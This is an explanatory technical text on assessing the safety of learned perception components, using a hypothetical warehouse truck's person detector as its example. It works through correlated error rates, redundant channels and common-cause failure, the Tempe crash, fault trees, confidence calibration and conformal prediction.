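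An error rate does not cover deliberate attacks. The failure probability weights each input by how often it occurs, and an attacker can make a rare input common. If one printed pattern in a billion images would make the detector miss a person, it adds almost nothing to the miss rate, but someone could print it on a jacket and be missed. The makers should report attack tests separately, giving the effort an attack took rather than a percentage. They may reasonably decide that the danger is small in a warehouse with controlled entry, but not for a car on a public road.

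With these additions, much of sensor engineering practice applies to the detector, which is in one respect easier to assess than a radar. Physical sensors differ from unit to unit, so their makers have to test a sample of them. Every truck's detector uses the same weights, so one good test covers the whole fleet, apart from differences between the cameras and computers.

Measured error rates still have to be connected to the accident they are meant to help prevent. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, consider a hypothetical network, held to the strictest assurance level, that steers an aircraft towards the centre line after touchdown. They hold that analysing such a model in isolation is not enough, and they argue from three properties that a safe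 product must have. Its specified behaviour must be what its users need, it must behave as specified, and anything it does beyond the specification must be harmless. Error rates measured separately for each condition are evidence for the second property. The traffic cone falls under the third, for which a low miss rate is not evidence.

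## How do component errors combine into a system's failure rate?

A warehouse owner wants to know how often the truck will hit somebody, but tests of the detector measure only the share of images in which it misses a person. To estimate the first figure from the second, engineers need to know how often people step into the truck's path, how many images the truck has in which to notice each person, how many of the people it misses get out of the way themselves, and whether the detector's errors are isolated or occur in several images in a row.

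### From images to encounters

Suppose a worker steps out from behind a rack 1.6 metres in front of the truck (the truck's figures are still invented). The truck travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs about 1.1 metres to stop. That leaves half a metre, or a third of a second, in which to start braking, enough for the detector to process three images. The worker is bending down, and the detector misses bending workers in 34 percent of images.

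The chance that a detector misses a bending worker in three images in a row depends on why it misses people. In one warehouse, every bending worker may be close to the edge of the detector's failure region, so sensor noise decides whether it finds them in each image. If the chance of a miss in each image is 34 percent and the noise is independent from image to image, the chance of three misses is 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34, or about 4 percent. In another warehouse, 34 of every 100 bending workers may be holding a dark crate in front of them. The detector misses these workers in every image and finds the other 66 in every image, so the chance of three misses is 34 percent. A test on shuffled single images would give a 34 percent miss rate for both warehouses.

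In most detectors, misses on successive images are probably partly correlated. If p is the miss rate per image and r is the chance that a miss is followed by another, the chance of three misses in a row is p × r². The makers can measure r by counting how often one miss follows another in recorded sequences, provided they kept the images in order. The formula assumes that only the previous image matters, so it underestimates the chance of longer runs, because a person whom the detector has missed ten times is probably one it can't detect at all.

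*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. Its tracking software, which keeps track of objects between images, drops the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the stopped car in 5 percent of images (an invented figure), the probability of 14 independent misses in a row would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If each miss made the next one 90 percent likely, the probability would be 1.3 percent.

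Missing a distant object may do no harm, so *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, counts only hazardous patterns, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres. For the truck, the hazardous pattern is a run of misses that lasts until it is too late to brake.

### From encounters to collisions

Once the makers know how many encounters the detector misses from start to finish, the rest is multiplication:

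collisions per hour = encounters per hour × share missed × share of missed people who do not step aside

Suppose people step into the truck's path 25 times an hour, and nine out of ten would move away in time even if the truck did not brake. Over 2,000 working hours a year, this gives the 5,000 dangerous encounters assumed earlier. The table uses the detector's overall miss rate of 2 percent per image and, for simplicity, assumes three images per encounter.

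| Chance of another miss after a miss | Encounters missed | Collisions per hour | One collision every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (independent errors) | 0.0008% | 0.00002 | 25 years |
| 50 percent | 0.5% | 0.0125 | 80 hours |
| 90 percent | 1.6% | 0.04 | 25 hours |
| 100 percent | 2% | 0.05 | 20 hours |

The same error rate per image can therefore mean a collision every 25 years or one every two and a half working days. Even the collision rate in the first row exceeds the warehouse's limit of one in 100 years.

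The last factor in the formula can also depend on the miss. Suppose one person in ten carries a large box. The detector misses 11 percent of these people and 1 percent of the others, which is 2 percent overall. People carrying a box also can't see the truck, so 46 percent of them fail to step aside, against 6 percent of the others, or 10 percent overall. Multiplying the two averages gives a collision in 0.2 percent of encounters, but working out each group separately gives 0.56 percent, because the people the detector misses are often the ones least likely to step aside.

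### When a single error is enough

The truck hits somebody only if several images in a row are wrong. Other systems fail as soon as any one result is wrong, so clustered errors are better for them than scattered ones. For example, Stadelmann and colleagues discuss an inspection model with 95 percent accuracy. They give a 78.5 percent chance of at least one error in an item's 30 images, without stating that this figure assumes independent errors.

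Suppose instead that one item in ten is shiny, and that the model gets 41 percent of images wrong on shiny items and 1 percent wrong on the others. Its accuracy is still 95 percent. Nearly every shiny item has at least one error, but only 26 percent of the others do, so 33 percent of all items have an error. If all the errors fell on the same items, that share could be as low as 5 percent. In every case the model makes an average of 1.5 errors per item. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that one should expect a wrong result from every use of the system, but even if errors were independent, about one item in five would have none.

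According to *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), errors that tend to occur together generally make a system more reliable if it fails when any step fails, and less reliable if it is redundant and fails only when all its parts fail. The expected number of errors stays the same.

A false alarm in a single image is enough to stop the truck. If the detector's 3.6 false alarms per hour of empty aisle are scattered, each one stops the truck. If they come from the shadows of passing forklifts, and each shadow triggers the detector in 12 successive images, the truck stops once every three hours and 20 minutes.

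### Two channels and a shared cause

The makers might add a second camera with its own detector and have the truck brake if either detector finds a person. If each camera-detector pair misses the person in 5 percent of encounters and the misses are independent, both pairs miss in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of encounters.

Hardware engineers have long distrusted this calculation, because one event, such as a power cut or a flood, can disable two devices at once. They call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that defeat both channels, while the remaining failures are independent:

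chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, those shared failures contribute 0.1 × 5 percent, or 0.5 percent. Independent failures contribute 4.5 percent squared, or about 0.2 percent. The total is about 0.7 percent, nearly three times the figure for fully independent channels.

Adding more channels does not shrink the shared term. With a third channel of the same kind, the joint miss rate would be 0.0125 percent if the channels were independent, but the model gives 0.51 percent. The relative error from assuming independence also grows as the channels improve. If each of two channels missed only one person in 1,000, independence would imply one joint miss in a million, while the model gives one in 10,000.

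The result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to estimate. Engineers can check whether two hardware devices share a power supply, a cable duct or a maintenance crew. Two machine-learning detectors may instead fail together because of the lighting in an aisle, or because both teams trained their detectors on photographs in which nobody sat on the floor.

A wrong assumption of independence is less dangerous if it makes the software more cautious. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) simulated a hidden event that caused errors in several readings at once. The software treated the readings as independent and kept a set of possible states of the scene, meant to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The actual probability stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the calculated one, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size.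 A method that chose a single state did badly under the same errors. For the truck, a larger set would mean more unnecessary stops.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared causes by having several teams write the same program without talking to one another. A vote among the versions would then override a mistake in any one of them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on a million more.

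Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from common misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong result when the computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. One of these programmers' versions failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

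The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other applications. They also did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, averaged over all possible groups, three versions with a majority vote failed about a tenth as often as a single version, though some groups were considerably worse than some single versions. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that using multiple versions has become attractive again because language models have made it cheap to produce many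 versions of a program.

Littlewood and colleagues explain why programs can fail together even if the teams worked in complete isolation. Their explanation comes from a model by Eckhardt and Lee, which rests on the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. For two separately written programs,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

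The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so the joint failure rate is almost always higher than it would be if the programs failed independently. In one of their invented examples, a typical program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs and two programs fail together on 0.37 percent, compared with 0.0034 percent under independence.

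The model fits detectors well. The truck's detector missed 0.5 percent of people in well-lit aisles, 4 percent of those wearing light clothing in dim aisles and 28 percent of those wearing dark clothing in dim aisles. These conditions made up 80, 17 and 3 percent of encounters. Suppose another company builds a second detector with the same three miss rates, and the two miss independently within each condition. Each misses 2 percent of people overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same person in 0.04 percent of encounters. The actual joint rate is 0.29 percent, and nine-tenths of it comes from people in dark clothing. The detectors can fail together without sharing a mistake, because the same people are hard for both to detect.

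Learned components have shown strongly dependent failures where researchers have measured them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Two agents with the same model failed together on 36.3 percent of their missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. If both agents failed equally often, each failed on about 38 percent of missions, and when one failed, the other also failed 95 percent of the time. This corresponds to a β of about 0.95 in the beta-factor model, far above the 0.1 assumed for the truck.

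In some of these pairs, one agent handed its work to the other, so a failure could have passed from the first to the second. But failures were also dependent when the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. The dependence was weaker between agents with models from different companies, but even in the weakest case, the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed. Agents differ greatly from person detectors, and their tasks probably vary more in difficulty. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also limits its conclusions about shared failures to the data sets and models it studied. The truck's makers would therefore have to measure β for their own pair of detectors by running both on the same recorded encounters and counting the joint misses.

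### Sensors with different weaknesses

Two channels can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that are required to use different methods, each with its own set of difficult inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

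Using different sensors is a natural way to achieve this. Suppose the truck's second channel uses a thermal camera. It works as well in the dark as in the light but has trouble in the well-lit aisles next to the heaters. It misses 2.25 percent of people in well-lit aisles and 1 percent in dim ones, so its overall miss rate is also 2 percent. If the misses are independent within each condition, both channels miss the same person in 0.025 percent of encounters. That is below the 0.04 percent for independent channels and less than a tenth of the figure for two ordinary cameras. Aircraft designers have long used the same principle, with instruments that measure speed or height by different physical methods.

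Redundant channels reduce a system's failure rate only to the extent that they stay separate. Dirt on a shared window can block two cameras at once, and a network that combines both images into one answer can be wrong even when both cameras work correctly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, which contained no reports of sensor or system failures. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

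| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
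| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It gave objects of the class "other" no goal and assumed they stood still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. She was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.2 seconds before the impact the software predicted she would stand still or move along the next lane.

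By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software was allowed to use. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to hold back for one second in such emergencies and leave the response to the human operator. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She had spent 34 percent of the driving time on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console.

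An error rate for single classifications would have revealed little of this danger, because the sensors kept detecting an object and the harm came from how the next piece of software reacted when its label changed. Suppose the truck's detector alternately labels a worker with a trolley "person" and "pallet" in successive images, and the tracking software starts again at each change. The detector may be right half the time, but the tracking software never has two successive positions from which to calculate her speed.

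The crash also shows the limits of diverse sensors. Lidar, radar and cameras work on different physical principles, but their results went into one system for classification and prediction, which had no independent check. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

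When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. The NTSB, which did not expect a system under development to classify everything correctly, criticized Uber for having too few other layers of protection against the errors it should have anticipated.

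### How a fault tree sets the detector's target

Engineers use a fault tree to decide how many layers a system needs and how reliable each must be. The branches of this diagram meet at "or" gates and "and" gates. At an "or" gate, any one event is enough to cause the failure, and engineers add the probabilities if they are small. At an "and" gate, all the events must happen, and engineers multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent.

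Under the warehouse's limit, the truck may fail to stop in at most one of every 500,000 dangerous encounters, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. It fails to stop if the brakes or controller fail, or if nothing detects the person. The makers might allot half of the limit, 10⁻⁶, to brake and controller failures and the other half to detection failures. If the camera detector is the only means of detection, it must then miss no more than one person in a million, and demonstrating this would take about 3 million encounters without a miss.

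A laser scanner changes the second branch into an "and" gate. Suppose the scanner fails on one demand in 10,000, and the makers reserve half of the branch, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for causes that defeat both devices. The other half allows the detector a miss rate of

5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻³

or one person in 200. About 600 encounters without a miss would support this at 95 percent confidence, so the scanner has made the detector's target 5,000 times easier to meet.

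The relaxation depends on multiplying the two failure rates, which is valid only if the devices fail independently. A scanner that sweeps the aisle at ankle height can't see a worker who leans out from a rack, and the camera may see only his head and one arm. If the scanner failed in one of 100 encounters that the detector missed, instead of one in 10,000, the joint rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 times the allowance for the whole branch. Testing can't rule this out, because the makers would need about 30,000 people whom the detector had missed, which at one miss in 200 means 6 million encounters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments also can't establish the independence of separately written programs at very high reliability. The makers have to argue instead from how the two devices work and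 look for situations that are hard for both.

The target must be in the right unit too. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, a paper from Fraunhofer, also derives targets for learned components from fault trees. In its stop-sign example, showing a miss rate below 0.002 with 99.99 percent confidence requires fewer than 149 misses in a test of 100,000 images. The paper describes the example as simplified. One simplification is that it counts images, although a car takes many images of each sign it approaches. Kaindl and Kramer note that the computer running the network can also fail, which adds another item to the fault tree.

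### Simple checks and slower driving

A check on the learned component allows a looser failure-rate target for that component only while the check is independent of it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) discusses a design in which a simple safety layer can override a vehicle's learned functions. The layer's designers may assume it is free of faults as long as it uses none of those functions' output. If it does use their output, that assumption no longer holds, and the safety guarantee needs a separate condition, that the functions supplying the layer's input are independent of those it checks.

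Soon after installing the scanner, the truck's makers would find that it stops the truck for every pallet that sticks out into the aisle. Letting the camera overrule the scanner whenever the detector reports no person would prevent these stops, but it would also remove the scanner's protection for any worker the detector misses. The "and" gate would be gone, and the truck would again depend on a detector tested for one miss in 200 to meet a target of one in a million. It would be safer to mark on a map the places where pallets belong and let the scanner ignore only those places.

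Driving more slowly also relaxes the target. At 0.5 metres per second, the truck stops within 13 centimetres, so a worker who steps out 1.6 metres ahead is in view for nearly three seconds before it is too late to brake. The detector gets about 29 images instead of three. The extra images make a miss caused by noise extremely unlikely, but they do not help with one caused by a dark crate unless the worker moves it. She can also use that time to walk away, and if the truck does hit her, it carries a ninth of the energy.

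A truck that always drove at this speed would move a third as many pallets, so the makers would want it to slow down only where the detector is likely to perform poorly. Fixed rules can cover some of these situations, because the software can use its map to detect when the truck is near a blind corner and can measure the brightness of the image. However, a person wearing a dark coat in a well-lit aisle would not trigger either rule.

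## Can the component's own confidence score show when it is wrong?

The detector's own scores might slow the truck where fixed rules do not. If a box with a score of 0.52 is less likely to be right than one with 0.98, the truck could respond to it more cautiously. The makers would first have to show that the scores track how often the detector is right. Even then, the scores would not warn of the worst errors, which are missed objects. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no confidence score because the detector never drew a box for it.

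### Stated and observed frequencies

Suppose the makers run the detector on recordings not used in training, collect 10,000 boxes that scored at least 0.5, and check each one by eye (the figures are again invented).

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Boxes that contain a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 500 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 0.70 | 58% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 77% |
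| 0.9 to 1 | 6,000 | 0.96 | 92% |

A detector is calibrated if the last two columns agree. This one is overconfident, since the share of real people falls short of the average score in every row. To get a single figure, the expected calibration error, engineers weight each row's gap by its share of the boxes and add the results:

0.05 × 15 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.60 × 4 = 6.55 percentage points

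Scores with a small calibration error can still be uninformative. About 81 percent of the 10,000 boxes contain a person, so a program that gave every box a score of 0.81 would be almost perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores could not distinguish the boxes that contain a person from those that don't.

With calibrated scores, the makers can calculate the braking threshold from the harm each error does. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, as assumed earlier, braking is better whenever the chance that a person is there exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. But the makers can apply this rule only if they know which raw score corresponds to a 1 percent chance. For such reasons, the National Academies want learned components to give calibrated uncertainties to the decision-making software.

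### Why raw scores are often too high

For an image that contains a person, the usual loss is −ln(s), where s is the score. The loss falls from 0.11 at a score of 0.90 to 0.01 at 0.99, so training keeps raising the score long after the network gets the image right. The simplest way to raise scores is to enlarge the weights. If training doubled the two weights and the offset of the unit worked by hand earlier, the sum would go from 0.8 to 1.6 and the score from 0.69 to 0.83, but the unit's answer would stay the same for every input. On the training images, where nearly all the answers are right, the higher scores are accurate. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its scores stay just as high.

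The best-known evidence dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues showed that the confidence scores of neural networks at the time often did not match their accuracy, as Sandireddy (2026) recounts in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*. In object detectors, this mismatch has additional causes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the clean-up routine of one detector, Faster R-CNN, turned object scores that were too low into scores that were too high.

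Labels can also contribute to poor calibration. If seven of eleven annotators see a person in a dim shape, an ordinary label still trains the network towards a score of 1. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked at least eleven annotators about each object and trained two detectors on the proportions instead. One became better calibrated on all four image collections, and the other on only two.

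We can no longer safely assume that newer networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt, a recent type of image classifier, gives confidence scores that are too low, and that current models stay much better calibrated on altered images than older ones do. But *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) finds that models often become overconfident on such images. The truck's makers therefore have to measure the calibration of their own detector.

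### Rescaling on held-out images

If the scores are too high in a regular way, the makers can correct them without retraining the network. One method, Platt scaling, takes the sum z that the logistic function turned into the raw score and calculates

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

The makers choose a and b so that the new scores fit a set of labelled images that the network has not trained on. For the table above, a = 1 and b = −0.6 work well, turning 0.55 into 0.40, 0.70 into 0.56, 0.85 into 0.76 and 0.96 into 0.93. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a stepped curve that never falls as the raw score rises. It can follow any rising pattern but may overfit a small sample, according to *Labels in Extremes* (2024). Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it suits scarce data.

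Platt scaling keeps the boxes in the same order by score, so by itself it corrects no errors, and it can cause some if the makers forget to move the threshold. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.35. If the truck still braked at a scaled score of 0.5, it would ignore every box with a raw score below about 0.65, and its miss rate would rise from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

Rescaling works well on current detectors when the held-out images resemble those in use. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues tested it on 14 detectors in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration errors from between 10.6 and 34.4 percentage points to between 6.7 and 8.9. Their measure is strict because it compares each score with how closely the box overlaps the real object. Penquitt and colleagues used a simpler measure, like the one in the table, for six detectors on four image collections.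 They found raw errors between 0.6 and 9.8 points, and at most 0.4 points after isotonic regression. Such averages can make detectors look better calibrated than they are, because detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, and these are almost always wrong, as expected at such low scores.

The choice of held-out images matters more than the choice of method. In one of Kuzucu and colleagues' comparisons, rescaling on images from the same collection reduced a detector's error from 12.8 points to 1.3. Rescaling on a different collection gave an error of 14.2, which was worse than not rescaling.

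The labels of the held-out images also have to be complete. Penquitt's team reviewed samples from two well-known image collections and found that the original labels missed 13 percent of the objects in COCO and 41.5 percent in KITTI, though the KITTI figure includes areas that its labels deliberately ignore. A correct box around an unlabelled person counts as an error, so the detector looks more overconfident than it is. Rescaling would then lower the scores for people the detector found but the annotators missed.

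Engineers need more information than the score to change which people the detector finds. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) left a person detector's weights unchanged and trained a small second model to rescore its candidate boxes. The small model used 100 numbers per box, including the box's shape and how far it agreed with the detector's normal output. On 319 crowd photographs with 7,246 labelled people, the rescored detector found 6,004, compared with 5,848 for the best rule that used raw scores alone. It found 300 people that the rule missed but lost 144 others. On one outside collection, rescoring brought no improvement. A rescoring model changes which people are found, so it is a new component, and the truck's makers would have to repeat the whole safety test.

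None of these corrections gives the probability that the next metre and a half of floor is empty, which is what matters most for the truck. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that detectors output no such probability, so there is nothing to rescale. Its substitute, built from the box scores, was well calibrated for areas of one size but not for other sizes. Size can make a large difference. If the floor ahead consists of 1,000 small patches, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being empty, the chance that all are empty is 37 percent if the patches are independent and could be as high as 99.9 percent if they are not.

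### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction outputs a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. It does not try to make each score accurate. For example, if a second network on the truck labels each object as a person, pallet, trolley or forklift, the makers could choose to have the list contain the right label 95 percent of the time.

1. They set aside 99 labelled objects that played no part in training.
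2. For each object, they calculate 1 minus the score that the network gave to the correct label. A high value means a poor fit.
3. They sort the 99 values from smallest to largest and take the 95th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. For a new object, they calculate the same value for each of the four labels and output every label whose value is at most 0.82, which means every label with a score of at least 0.18.

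If the network gives a new object scores of 0.55 for a person, 0.30 for a pallet, 0.10 for a trolley and 0.05 for a forklift, the output is "person or pallet", and the truck brakes because the list includes a person. If the pallet's score is 0.97, the output is "pallet" alone.

The guarantee holds because, if the new object comes from the same source as the 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 values are in order. It has a 95 percent probability of landing in one of the first 95 places, where its correct label passes the cut-off. In general, for n held-out examples and a target of 95 percent, the cut-off is the value in place 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. A poor network produces longer lists, but the guarantee still applies. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) emphasises that it holds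 whatever model made the predictions.

The only assumption is that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This assumption fails if the held-out cases come from a different warehouse, or if they were collected in summer and the truck is working in December.

Conformal prediction also needs large samples. With fewer than 19 examples, a 95 percent target has no usable cut-off, so the list has to contain every label. A 99.9 percent target needs at least 999 examples, and a target of one wrong list in a million needs at least 999,999.

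The 95 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the makers might have drawn, and they draw only one. Roughly one maker in ten who follows the recipe will end up with a cut-off that covers less than 92 percent of future cases. More examples narrow this spread. (The 95 percent is a rate of correct lists, not a confidence level of the kind used in testing.)

### Ninety-five percent by day and by night

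The average over cases can hide more than the average over samples. Suppose that 90 percent of the objects come up by day, when the lists are right 97 percent of the time, and 10 percent by night, when they are right 77 percent of the time:

0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 77% = 95%

The guarantee holds exactly, even though nearly one in four lists is wrong for the night shift. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but could still be wrong for every patient under 25. Calibration has the same weakness. If 80 percent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a person overall, the share could be 84 percent by day and 44 percent by night. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) also illustrates a prediction that is perfectly calibrated on average but badly calibrated for particular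 inputs.

The makers can calculate a separate cut-off for each condition they can name in advance. With 99 objects recorded at night, they can set a cut-off that gives the 95 percent rate for the night shift on its own. But they would then want another for dark coats at night, and another for people crouching in dark coats at night, and would soon have too few examples for each.

A guarantee for every single condition is impossible without further assumptions. The makers almost certainly have no held-out example of any one exact combination of coat, posture, distance and brightness. Their data cannot rule out that the network fails there while succeeding in every neighbouring condition, as the two-unit network did at an outline value of 0.82. To be safe, the method would have to list every label nearly every time. The same reasoning applies to every other combination, so the lists would be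 useless everywhere. Barber and colleagues cite the proof for predictions of a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, where the intervals would need infinite average length at almost every condition that can vary continuously.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee of 95 percent for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude solution is to raise the overall target to 99.5 percent. Errors then occur in at most 0.5 percent of cases, and even if all of them fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of it. They proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. For groups of one percent, the overall target would be 99.95 percent, and the truck would classify most pallets as possible people. Assuming that similar conditions give similar results would help, because the makers could then use held-out examples from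 nearby conditions, but training and testing already rely on this assumption.

### What a lower miss rate costs

An alarm has only two answers, so the conformal method reduces to choosing a threshold. Sandireddy did this for two small, publicly available fire and smoke detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s. He sorted the scores of held-out images that showed fire or smoke and used the limit on misses to pick one of those scores as the threshold. With 99 images and a 5 percent limit, it would be the fifth-lowest score. He tested the threshold on other images from the same collection and repeated this for 200 random splits.

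The usual threshold of 0.5 had very different effects on the two detectors. YOLOv8n missed 17.3 percent of the images with fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4 percent. To miss 5 percent, they needed thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42. The calibrated thresholds met every target on average, at the following cost when the software raised the alarm on the strength of the highest-scoring box:

| Permitted share of missed images | False alarms, YOLOv8n | False alarms, YOLOv5s |
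|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

Reducing misses from 5 to 1 percent multiplied the false alarms by four or five. A truck with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent would stop unnecessarily about 500 times an hour. False-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary footage, because the images without fire in this collection often show look-alikes such as fog.

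The trade-off is steep partly because some of the missed images had no box at all, even though the software kept every box with a score of 0.001 or more. No threshold can recover those images. The average also hid a weaker result for smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. With the limit set at 5 percent, both detectors found 95 percent or more of the images that showed only fire, but about 91 to 92 percent of those that showed only smoke. The study is a preprint on a single collection of images, which Sandireddy split at random, so his new cases resembled the held-out ones by design. New cases in a real installation might not.

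### Slowing down or asking a person

The truck could brake for scores of 0.5 or more and slow to 0.5 metres per second for scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The earlier figures for these two thresholds imply about 25 needless slowdowns per hour of empty aisle. If each slowdown lasted three seconds and delayed the truck by two seconds, the truck would lose less than a minute an hour. It would slow in two-fifths of the images in which a person is present and it would otherwise have driven on. In the other three-fifths, it would still carry on at full speed because the score is below 0.3 or there is no box.

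Slowing down also lets a car gather more information. The National Academies describe a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may allow its cameras to recognise the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and seems able to move, the car should keep well away.

A component abstains when it gives no answer and leaves the decision to somebody else. Oksuz (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, argues that detectors should be able to flag a whole scene for human intervention when their predictions are unreliable. A remote operator could not react within the third of a second that the truck has, so the truck would have to stop before the operator reviewed the scene. In the calibration table, boxes with scores below 0.8 make up a fifth of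 all boxes and half of the 1,870 false ones. An operator who reviewed only the stops caused by these boxes could quickly release the truck from half of its false alarms. This would save time, but it would not help a person whom the detector had missed, because the truck would not have stopped.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A high score can also come from an input unlike anything in the training images. If the hand-worked unit received an outline value of 5 and a rack value of 0, its sum would be 9.5 and its score 0.9999, even though no training image had an outline value above 1. The unit multiplies and adds whatever it receives, and a larger sum gives a higher score.

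A novelty detector is a separate check that compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. It would easily catch an outline value of 5. But if the warehouse buys a flat cleaning robot that gives the unit an outline value of 0.1 and a rack value of 0.2, the same as bare floor, the detector could not distinguish the robot from bare floor using these two numbers. According to the National Academies, this is a general difficulty, because networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task requires. Training on more varied data helps, but the data may still not vary in every way that matters.

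Valentin notes that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores, so any threshold lets some unfamiliar inputs through and stops some familiar ones. The problem is worse when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the novelty detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Of the 36,000 images in an hour, it would correctly flag about three and wrongly flag about 360. Either the truck would have to take every flag seriously, or its makers would have to raise the threshold and catch fewer unfamiliar images.

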